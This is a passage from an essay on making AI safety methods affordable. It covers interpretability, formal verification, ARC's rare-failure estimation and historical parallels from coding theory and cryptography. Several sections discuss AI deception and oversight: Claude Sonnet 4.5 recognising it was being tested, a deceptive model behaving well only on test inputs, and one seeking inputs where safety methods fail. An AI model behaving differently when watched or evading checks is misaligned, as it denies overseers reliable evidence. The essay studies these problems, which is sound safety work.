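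In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduced only the links through which attention heads move information between words. They retrained an existing model with seven billion weights until it used about 0.4% of these links, which made it slightly worse at predicting text. The circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. But these circuits are in the retrained model, and the original may have produced the same answers in another way.

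| Work | What becomes sparse | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 99.9% of weights | 100–1,000 times a dense model's computing | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Mack and colleagues | Active features at each layer | 8–14 times a dense model's training cost | 1.3 billion weights |
| Yan and colleagues | About 68% of weights | Under 1% of the text needed for sparse training | All of GPT-2 Small; one table in a 27-billion-weight model |
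| Draye and colleagues | More than 99% of attention links | Retraining an existing model | 7 billion weights |

Methods that need fewer resources appeared within a year of the original paper. But each loses part of the original method's appeal, which was that a person could follow every connection in a circuit. Daniel Dewey had a similar worry about MIRI's theories, but here researchers can at least run both versions and compare them.

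### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

The best-known methods for studying large models leave the model unchanged. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, is a smaller program trained on a record of the model's internal activity. It represents the activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a long list, then tries to reconstruct the original activity from those features alone. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature and name it, for example, "legal language". Mack and colleagues cite a report of up to 34 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

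A developer pays for the autoencoder once for each model, and customers' answers cost no more than before. The autoencoder is still expensive, because a large model needs a very long list of features, often at many layers. Mack and colleagues point out a deeper uncertainty about whether the model itself uses these features. They might reflect patterns in the training text or in the autoencoder's own design. In the parity model, by contrast, the next step of the calculation receives only the selected features, so it has to use them.

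Researchers use circuit tracing to study how features affect one another. They train a transcoder, which imitates part of the model's calculation using sparse features, whereas an autoencoder only describes the activity at one point. They can then draw a graph of how features in early layers led to a particular answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit tracing, unlike their own method, works on commercial models. They also note that it does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that researchers generally have to draw a new graph for each prompt.

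The graphs can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the technique on a toy model whose mechanism the researchers already knew. The transcoder could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right answers but hid the real process. An auditor could therefore miss the intermediate step in which a model evaluates whether to deceive someone.

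One expense, training a separate autoencoder to interpret the model, may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's ordinary neurons describe its activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. However, a short list of active neurons helps only if people can tell what the neurons represent. Work on autoencoders also continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presented a new variant in June 2026.

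### An audit before release

The clearest example of interpretability changing a safety test involved a much simpler technique. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model appeared to behave perfectly, but it had often recognised that it was in a test. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

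Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a conversation with a real user. They calculated the difference and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so they could run their checks again. The method takes almost no compute compared with training a sparse model or an autoencoder, and some companies use similar arithmetic in low-compute detectors that run in their products. It works only when researchers already know which concept they want to change, and it does not explain what led the model to treat the evaluation as a test.

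### Full understanding or useful results?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the pursuit of near-complete understanding contributed nothing in this case and the result came from a basic subtraction. His team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it tried to improve their scores for reconstructing a model's activity, but he says this taught him little about whether they were useful. When the team then tried them on practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew what concept they were looking for.

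The team now starts with a safety problem and chooses a similar task that it can study on present models. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to look for objective evidence of a useful result after about two weeks. Nanda argues that this approach is more practical now because current models show behaviour that researchers could not study a year earlier, such as recognising when they are being tested.

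Leo Gao, the sparse-model paper's lead author, defends the goal of full understanding. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a debugger that shows the whole program at work. Outside tests may not distinguish an honest model from a scheming one. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working. Some researchers also hope to build formal proofs on this understanding.

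In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the expense a "terrible cost" and says his team accepts it because the circuits are so clean. He hopes that fully understanding a model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would reveal common patterns that make the next model easier to understand. On this view, a method that can never run on a frontier model may still lead to one that can. The argument for solving a problem in principle first is the same, except that Gao's team can run its experiments now.

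The two sides disagree most directly about how to tell whether research is succeeding. Gao says the strictest tests of an explanation give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers have plenty of room for measurable progress. Nanda's experience with autoencoders suggests that such scores can improve without anyone learning to do anything useful. The false circuits in the replication add to this concern, but they also support Gao's call for stricter tests.

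One reader of Gao's argument doubted that full understanding was possible, because a capable model contains more detail than any person could absorb. The reader added that if the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, Gao's approach is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The reader still wanted people to pursue most of the research Gao favours, partly because it might apply to future systems.

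Nanda's evidence supports starting with methods that need few resources when researchers can name the danger and measure it on a current model, as they could with test awareness. It gives less support for relying on these methods to find dangers nobody has thought of. His team found autoencoders most useful for that kind of search, despite the resources they require.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a third approach, training an AI assistant to do the interpreting. The assistant learns to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, but must pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. It can then answer questions about the model. More data and computing should improve the assistant without requiring more human labour, although people would need ways to check its answers, such as changing part of the model and seeing whether the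 predicted effect occurs.

By November 2026, researchers had not settled on one approach. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ambitious and pragmatic programmes among six current directions. It says it is unclear whether existing methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. It also warns that a partial or mistaken explanation can give developers false confidence, a danger that making the methods cheaper would not remove.

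## Is formal proof of safety becoming affordable?

Some researchers who want to understand models completely hope to turn that understanding into proofs about what a model will do. In formal verification, someone writes a proof that a system meets a written specification, and a small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. Users therefore don't have to trust whoever found the proof, even if it was an AI.

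A proof covers every case in the specification, not just the cases somebody tested. A company could prove that its sorting program's output is in ascending order for every possible list. But a program that always returned an empty list would also pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company would also have to specify that the output contains the same items as the input, and no proof checker would detect that this requirement was missing.

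### What it cost to verify seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Researchers at Trustworthy Systems, an Australian group, completed a proof of its main code in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. It would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. Designing, writing, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. About half of that went into verifying the kernel itself, and much of the rest into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

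The proof shows that the code does what its mathematical specification describes and nothing else. It left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. It assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler, which turns C into processor instructions, made no mistakes. Later work extended the proof to the instructions the compiler produces, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

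Proofs of this kind seem to work in practice. The seL4 project cites a test of CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. The testers used about six years of processor time trying to make a development version produce wrong code. They failed, although they had succeeded with every other compiler they tried. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers in a US military research programme, including on a helicopter built to carry a crew. seL4 has found users mainly in defence, while some phones ran a similar microkernel without such a proof.

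An older industry estimate put the cost of a microkernel with traditional high-assurance testing at about $1,000 a line. In *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Gernot Heiser, one of the seL4 project's leaders, calculated that seL4 was much cheaper than that but two to three times as expensive as ordinary software. That is a development tax of 100% to 200%, and the proof adds no overhead when the kernel runs. Heiser attributed most of the expense to labour, because people had written nearly all of the proof by hand.

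The overhead may be higher for larger systems. At seL4's rate, a million-line program would take almost 2,900 person-years, and Ammann notes that proof effort has usually scaled poorly with size.

### Can a small change alter a network's answer?

Engineers can design a kernel to make its behaviour easier to prove, but they have less control over a neural network because training sets its weights. Researchers therefore usually try to prove something narrow, such as that no input within a given range can change the network's output. For an image classifier, the range might include every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one shade in 255 at each pixel. There are far too many of these pictures to test one by one.

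Much of the difficulty comes from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Take a network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output is their sum. The output never exceeds 1, because *x* cannot be positive and negative at once. But each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums gives a limit of 2. A verifier can prove the tighter limit by considering positive and negative values of *x* separately. With *n* units, it may have to consider 2ⁿ cases.

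Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the exact problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and part of the network rules out values in between. The output reaches 1 only if the statements satisfy every clause of the puzzle. A verifier that can tell whether any input produces a 1 can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. No known method avoids exponential growth in running time on the hardest puzzles.

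Most real networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each had 300 ReLUs, which could mean checking about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, but their program could ignore many of the units. They proved, for example, that a network would never report the way was clear when another aircraft was close and on a collision course. Some of the original proofs took seconds and others days.

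Researchers now compare their tools at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks with up to 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools and has the same maximum network size.

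| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter for chatbots | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its category |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is safe for a range of positions and speeds |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to a picture do not change its label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more points in a picture do not change its label |

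The transformers are the most relevant because leading language models also use that design. Those in the competition had only two or three layers. The version of Gemma 4 in the first section has 31 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as VGGNet-16 and about 400,000 times as many as the largest of these transformers. Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, which are probably larger.

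The winning tool settled 94% of the tasks in the main part of the 2026 competition. Time is still a serious limit, even for small networks. In a separate trial on image classifiers trained to allow such proofs, the same tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and ran out of time on 2,994. It failed to finish 7% of the tasks for one network and 14% for a wider version of the same design.

Training a network this way also lowers its accuracy. When developers required protection against changes of eight shades instead of two, the accuracy of one design fell from 84% to 57%. Even a successful proof establishes only that small changes do not alter a label, and the original label may be wrong.

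### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious plan is to prove that an AI's actions will have acceptable effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

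For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how power stations, cables and demand respond to its commands. The specification might limit how much the AI could raise the probability of a blackout, compared with doing nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to provide evidence that their systems meet such specifications. They also thought that systems with these guarantees could remain competitive with systems without them.

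This plan may work however large frontier models become, because only a simpler controller designed by the model has to be verified. The model can also supply a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For example, suppose a heating controller halves the gap between a room's temperature and 20°C every minute. The certificate can use the square of that gap, which always shrinks, so the temperature must settle near 20°C. A checker only needs to confirm that the square shrinks from every starting temperature, without simulating every possible day. Ammann expects AI to search for certificates like this for systems far too complicated for people to analyse by hand.

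The world model is harder to defend. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but nobody has equations for how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice. A proof about an inaccurate model could give false confidence. Ammann's programme aims to support models that include a range of possible behaviours where the true probabilities are unknown. It also plans to monitor running systems to detect when the world stops matching the model. Some designs would then hand control to a simpler backup. This works if the monitoring detects the mismatch before the damage is done. It would help less against an AI that persuaded people of something false, since the harm might appear years later.

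### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at launch, wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

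In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the training into tools for writing and checking proofs.

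In May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, described a second change. She wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One proposed demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme will end in late 2027.

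ARIA's experience partly supports leaving cost until later. Companies' spending on general AI made one expensive part of ARIA's plan unnecessary. But governments and companies also had to agree to use the gatekeeper, and better AI did not make them more likely to agree.

### What happens to the price when AI writes the proofs

Proof is well suited to AI because a checker can catch the AI's mistakes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) applies this to theorems from the seL4 kernel. One of them states that exchanging two capabilities, the kernel's tokens of permission, leaves all its objects in a valid state. A language model suggests several possible next steps in a proof. The program scores each partial proof by multiplying the probabilities the model gave its steps, then extends the highest-scoring ones. A partial proof with two steps at 50%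 and 40% scores 20%, and the program may switch to another that scores higher.

Language models without this kind of help struggled with seL4's proofs. Those proofs contain long sequences of commands and rely on specialised shortcuts and intermediate results that developers prepare for verifying software. An AI has to learn these conventions as well as the logic.

So far there is clearer evidence that AI has cut the cost of writing software than the cost of proving it correct. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, a job estimated to take engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She adds that the ability to verify software has not kept pace. Over two months, two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner.

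Vibecheck's result still came from a test, and a verifier can itself contain bugs. Eight of the other tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. One of them gave 955, most of them caused by a late bug. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users could then rely on a verifier without knowing who or what wrote it.

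Cheaper proofs would reduce the tax on verified software only if the cost of proof fell faster than the cost of ordinary code. Suppose that ordinary code costs $100 a line and verified code costs $250, because the proof adds $150. If AI makes the proof 90% cheaper, verified code costs $115 a line and the tax falls from 150% to 15%. If AI makes ordinary code 90% cheaper too, the prices become $10 and $25, and the tax is 150% again. Verified software would still be much cheaper than before, which might be enough for a power company but not for a software company whose rivals skipped the proofs.

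### Someone still has to write the specification

Dalrymple argues that an AI will find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because it has to prove its code correct in all cases. This holds for what the specification covers, but an AI good at finding easy ways to pass could still return the empty list from the sorting example. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and part of her programme aims to help people examine them.

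The software company from the first section could specify that its code never reads another customer's files, and an AI might prove this cheaply. To specify that its code never harms anyone, the company would first have to say what counts as harm, and to whom, which more computing power would not settle. People affected by a system may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so ARIA has funded work on how to combine their preferences.

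One network in the 2026 competition shows how a specification can be narrower than it sounds. It is a filter that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. Its developers turned each question and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. Treating each list as a point, they drew the smallest box that contained them all. The tools try to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box. But a user's wording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the separate model that turns sentences into numbers.

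A specification for an AI's conduct in general would have to cover far more. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group founded by Paul Christiano, would also need one for its own approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of its researchers, describes it as a mathematically defined function that scores an AI's outputs or their effects on the world. An unbounded solution would do, since the function could be slow and impractical. The researcher considers defining this function the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and observes that no concise set of rules has ever captured morality well. One alternative is an AI that defers to what its user will later conclude, but then the AI must not manipulate the user into a favourable conclusion.

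### Proofs that have to be short

In most of this work, researchers choose what to prove and then look for ways to prove it with fewer resources. Gross and colleagues (2024) made proof length part of the problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list, and tried to prove that a model was right at least a certain share of the time.

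The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers between 1 and 64, that takes about 17 million runs, and for lists of eight it takes about 280 trillion. Someone who understands how the model works may be able to avoid most of these runs. If they could show that only comparisons between pairs of numbers mattered, for instance, a proof could check 4,096 pairs, however long the list was. Gross and colleagues found that understanding the model better let them write proofs that took less computation.

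Their method also gives a way to grade explanations. If an explanation leaves out something the model does, the proof has to allow for the omission and can guarantee a smaller share of correct answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can apply this test to explanations from any source. The test could help identify the misleading circuits described in the previous section, because an inaccurate explanation should give a weak guarantee or require a long proof.

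So far, the method has worked only on toy models with a single layer. Gross and colleagues identified a major obstacle, which they call "compounding structureless errors". Any explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof must cover the worst case, in which their effects all add up. If 100 irregularities can each shift an answer by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1. If the shifts were independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical total would be at most about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case proof and accept estimates of what typically happens.

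### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

ARC has adopted this weaker standard, with a strict limit on computing time. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) compares every method with random testing, in which a developer runs a model on many random inputs and counts how often it behaves catastrophically. ARC wants an algorithm that estimates that rate from the model's structure, at least as accurately and in no more time.

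For example, suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so a developer would need about 10¹⁸ random tests to see the catastrophe once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results.

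ARC's algorithm would receive an explanation of the model, written in a formal language that people might not be able to read. The explanation could be at most a fixed multiple of the model's size. Without further conditions, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to answer a family of related questions well on average. ARC also hopes to find the explanation during training, in no more time than training takes. That would be an alignment tax of up to 100%, which ARC calls a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. A constant 100% tax would fail Christiano's 2017 criterion but meet the looser standard he accepted two years later.

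The algorithm must never assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. A deceptive model might behave well on every test input, so ARC does not want to treat that good behaviour as evidence about other inputs. But an estimate, unlike a proof, can treat two parts of a model as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, so it can be wrong.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for simple networks with random weights. Their method calculates how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next. For a single ReLU whose input follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives the exact average output, which is about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. In a full network, the units' values are related,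 so the method also tracks how they vary together in pairs, threes and larger groups.

In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, random sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations to match the method's accuracy, and with four hidden layers, 10 to 100 times as many. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These figures do not translate directly into time saved, because other steps take up most of the current code's running time.

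The method was especially good at estimating rare events. It used about as much computing as 5,700 random tests to estimate the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, and its typical error was under 30%. A developer running 5,700 tests would probably not see such an event. If the method worked on real models, developers could train them to avoid failures that had never occurred in a test.

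The method's guarantees cover only random weights, however, and real models have trained ones. Training adds structure that an estimate can miss if it treats the weights as random. Cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can work out its structure from the finished code. ARC therefore plans to watch a network while it trains and record each new piece of structure as it forms. It would then have to turn those records into explanations that its algorithms could use. According to the overview of ARC's work, the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

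## How long have other fields taken to make a known solution cheap?

ARC cannot say whether or when its methods will work on trained models. Several older fields have gone from proving that something was possible to doing it at a price people would pay. Their histories give a rough idea of how long this takes and what can delay it.

### Error-correcting codes

Noise on a radio link flips some of the bits in a message. The simplest protection is to send every bit three times, so that if 101 arrives, the original was probably 111. This triples the length of the message, and it fails whenever noise flips two of the three copies.

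In 1948, two years before his chess paper, Claude Shannon proved that far better codes exist. Every channel has a maximum rate, now called the Shannon limit, and at any rate below it some code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Shannon showed that a long code chosen at random would almost certainly work. This was an unbounded solution, like his search through every game of chess, because a random code has no pattern for the receiver to exploit, so decoding a 100-bit message means comparing the signal with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible messages.

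Costello and Forney's *Channel Coding* (2006) describes two groups of researchers who looked for better codes. Algebraic coding theorists sought elegant codes whose valid messages differed from one another as much as possible. The other group, which followed Peter Elias of MIT, sought codes that performed well for the work needed to decode them. The second approach eventually reached the Shannon limit.

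Elias's student Robert Gallager invented the most important of these codes in 1960. They use many small checks, each requiring a handful of bits to contain an even number of ones. If a check covers three bits and the receiver is fairly sure that the first is 1 and the second is 0, the third is probably 1. The decoder estimates the probability that each bit is 1, then uses the overlapping checks to revise these estimates in repeated rounds. Each check covers only a few bits, so the work in each round grows in proportion to the length of the message.

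Gallager's decoder would still have needed thousands of the computers of its day, according to an article from the National Academies Press, and engineers largely forgot it for more than 30 years. Costello and Forney find the early neglect easy to understand, but not why it lasted until the mid-1990s, when computers were far faster. Interest revived after 1993, when Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes, in which two simple decoders repeatedly exchange probabilities. Turbo codes needed only about 10% more power than the theoretical minimum, while the best earlier codes had needed more than twice the minimum. Many experts assumed the inventors had made a mistake. David MacKay and Daniel Spielman soon rediscovered codes like Gallager's, and later versions came within about 1% of the minimum.

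Third-generation mobile phones used turbo codes. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (Shafi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gallager's codes replaced them for data in 5G, and that current plans for 6G keep the 5G coding. Gallager's idea took almost 60 years to become standard in new mobile networks.

Another decoding method went from a mathematical proof to a relatively cheap chip in less than ten years. Andrew Viterbi introduced it in 1967 as a step in the proof, and Jerry Heller of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory saw that it would be practical for short codes. The company Linkabit soon built a prototype that filled a rack, and it had the chip by about 1975. NASA was an ideal customer because a slightly better code was worth a great deal on a distant spacecraft, and the decoder could stay on the ground, where its size and cost hardly mattered.

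### Computing on encrypted data

In 1978, Ronald Rivest and two colleagues asked whether a computer could process encrypted data without decrypting it. If it could, a hospital could send encrypted records to a cloud company, which would analyse them and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital could open. Cryptographers call this fully homomorphic encryption.

A toy scheme shows why it was difficult. The user chooses a secret number, 101, and hides each bit by adding a multiple of 101 and a small even number. A 1 might become 5 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 512, and a 0 might become 7 × 101 + 4 = 711. The user decrypts by dividing by 101 and looking at the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0.

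The server can multiply 512 by 711 without knowing the secret. The result, 364,032, leaves a remainder of 28, which is even, so the user correctly reads 1 × 0 as 0. But the remainder is now larger, because it is the product of the original remainders, 7 and 4. If the server multiplies by 512 again, the remainder should be 28 × 7 = 196, but that is more than 101, so the user gets 95 instead. Because 95 is odd, the user reads a 1 where the correct answer is 0.

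Craig Gentry found a way around this in 2009. The user gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server runs the decryption procedure while the data stays encrypted. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with a small error, so the calculation can continue as long as necessary.

In 2011, Gentry and Shai Halevi reported that the refreshing step took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the level of security. By 2016, another group's scheme took less than a tenth of a second. On standard chips in 2026, encrypted computing still takes thousands or tens of thousands of times as long as ordinary computing, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. At 10,000 times the cost, the software company's one-cent answer would cost $100.

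Faster chips cannot remove the cause of some of this overhead. *SoK: Understanding Virtual Machines over Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), a survey of more than 125 works, concludes that programs behave differently on encrypted data because the computer cannot read the data it is processing. An ordinary program needs about 20 comparisons to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, since each comparison rules out half of the remaining names. A server that cannot read the result of a comparison cannot rule out either half, so it would normally have to go through the whole list. The overhead of such a search grows with the size of the list.

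Special chips help reduce the remaining slowdown. Intel's Heracles, developed over five years under a US military research programme, ran encrypted calculations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as one of Intel's best server processors. According to a summary on daily.dev, it could check 100 million encrypted ballots in 23 minutes instead of 17 days. But companies can build special chips for unencrypted work too, so these results don't mean that encrypted computing is now only a few times slower than ordinary computing.

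The uses of homomorphic encryption so far are narrow or experimental. Apple announced in 2024 that its phones could look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the company running the database. Tian Ruiying (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that several Chinese banks were exploring encrypted credit scoring for small businesses. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google tool that converts trained AI models to run on encrypted data, with four small models as examples. In November 2026, the start-up Belfort previewed a fully encrypted chatbot. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), the chatbot runs a language model with eight billion parameters at two tokens a second, over 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about four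 minutes.

### Short proofs of computation

Suppose a company pays someone else to run a long calculation and wants to know that the answer is correct without repeating the work. In the early 1990s, theorists proved that a computer can rewrite a proof of correctness in a very redundant form, so that any proof of a false answer contains errors almost everywhere. If at least half of the possible checks would reveal an error, 20 random checks would all miss it only about once in a million times.

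The rewritten proof was far too long to send. In 1992, Joe Kilian solved this with the kind of short commitment code that Chen and colleagues later used to check an AI's answers. Silvio Micali then used a mathematical function to select which places to check, so the prover and verifier no longer had to exchange messages back and forth. The prover could send one short message that anyone could verify.

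It took about two more decades and different mathematics to make this practical. In 2013, Bryan Parno and colleagues, including Gentry, built a system called Pinocchio. Its proofs were 288 bytes long whatever the calculation, and checking one typically took about 10 milliseconds, between 100,000 and 10 million times less than in earlier systems. The cryptocurrency Zcash adopted proofs of this kind in 2016 to hide payment details. Chen and colleagues describe such proofs as already widely used.

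Producing a proof still takes much more work than the calculation itself, but some users can share one proof. In many cryptocurrencies, thousands of computers repeat every calculation because their operators don't trust one another. If 10,000 computers would otherwise each run a calculation, one proof that takes as much work as 1,000 runs saves about 90% of the total. It would save no work for a single customer checking one answer.

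### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two tables of numbers, or matrices, is the main calculation in modern AI. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ multiplications for tables with *n* rows and columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can split a large table into four blocks, apply the trick to the blocks, and repeat this within each block. The total number of multiplications then grows as about *n* to the power of 2.81, and ten rounds of splitting removes almost three quarters of them.

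Over the next five decades, theorists lowered this exponent to about 2.371, but their methods save nothing on real computers. *Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication* (2025) notes that much of this research applies only to tables with more than 10¹⁰⁰ rows, and the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Of the methods suitable for tables of realistic size, the one with the lowest exponent dated from 1982.

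In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. In November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent, and wrote out the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) turned the October result into instructions that a programmer could follow. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because the fixed factor in front of *n* to the power of 9/4 is enormous. Even without that factor, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would make multiplication only about three times as fast for tables with 10,000 rows. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) expects no change to practical computing.

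OpenAI's November paper also states that multiplying tables with *n* rows takes at least ½*n*^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, although the Lean version covers only the exponent, not this exact figure. For 10,000 rows, the minimum is 500 million, while the school method uses a trillion. This gap leaves room for a much faster practical method, but the theory gives little help in finding one.

### Linear programming, where practice came first

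Choosing a factory's most profitable mix of products, given limited materials and labour, is a linear programming problem. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 while working on planning for the US Air Force. It starts at one corner and keeps moving to a more profitable neighbouring corner until no neighbouring corner has a higher profit.

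Businesses and governments relied on the simplex method for decades without any proof that it would finish in reasonable time. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty designed problems on which it visits every corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added variable, passing 10¹⁵ at 50 variables. Such problems hardly ever arose in practice. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that a different method always takes polynomial time, but it was usually slower than simplex on real problems. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method had a polynomial guarantee and could compete in practice. Around 2001, Spielman, who had rediscovered Gallager's codes, and Shang-Hua Teng explained much of simplex's success by showing that small random changes to a problem's numbers make the expected number of steps polynomial, even in the bad cases.

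Anyone who had insisted on a polynomial-time guarantee would have waited 32 years and then got a worse tool. This is a reason to do practical work on safety methods that nobody fully understands, but only where a failure is easy to see and does little harm. A slow run of the simplex method wastes time, and the user can see that it hasn't finished. A safety method that fails on rare inputs may give no sign that it has failed, and a deceptive AI would have a reason to look for those inputs.

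### What separated quick from slow

| Goal | First proof that it was possible | First practical use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly error-free messages close to the Shannon limit | 1948 | Weaker codes in space from 1968, turbo codes after 1993 | Mobile phones in the 2000s |
| Computing on encrypted data | 2009 | Narrow tasks by 2024 | Not yet |
| Short proofs of computation | About 1992 | 2013–2016 | By 2026, mainly in cryptocurrencies |
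| Matrix multiplication with an exponent below 2.4 | About 1990 | None | None |
| Linear programming in guaranteed polynomial time | 1979 | 1984, though simplex dates from 1947 | 1990s |

Faster computers helped only after someone had found a method whose computation grew slowly with the size of the problem. Costello and Forney estimate that hardware became about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006. A receiver that compares the signal with every possible message can use that speedup to decode messages only 20 bits longer. The same speedup made Gallager's method practical, because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the message. Both codes and short proofs needed a second idea to become practical, and speeding up the original construction would not have been enough.

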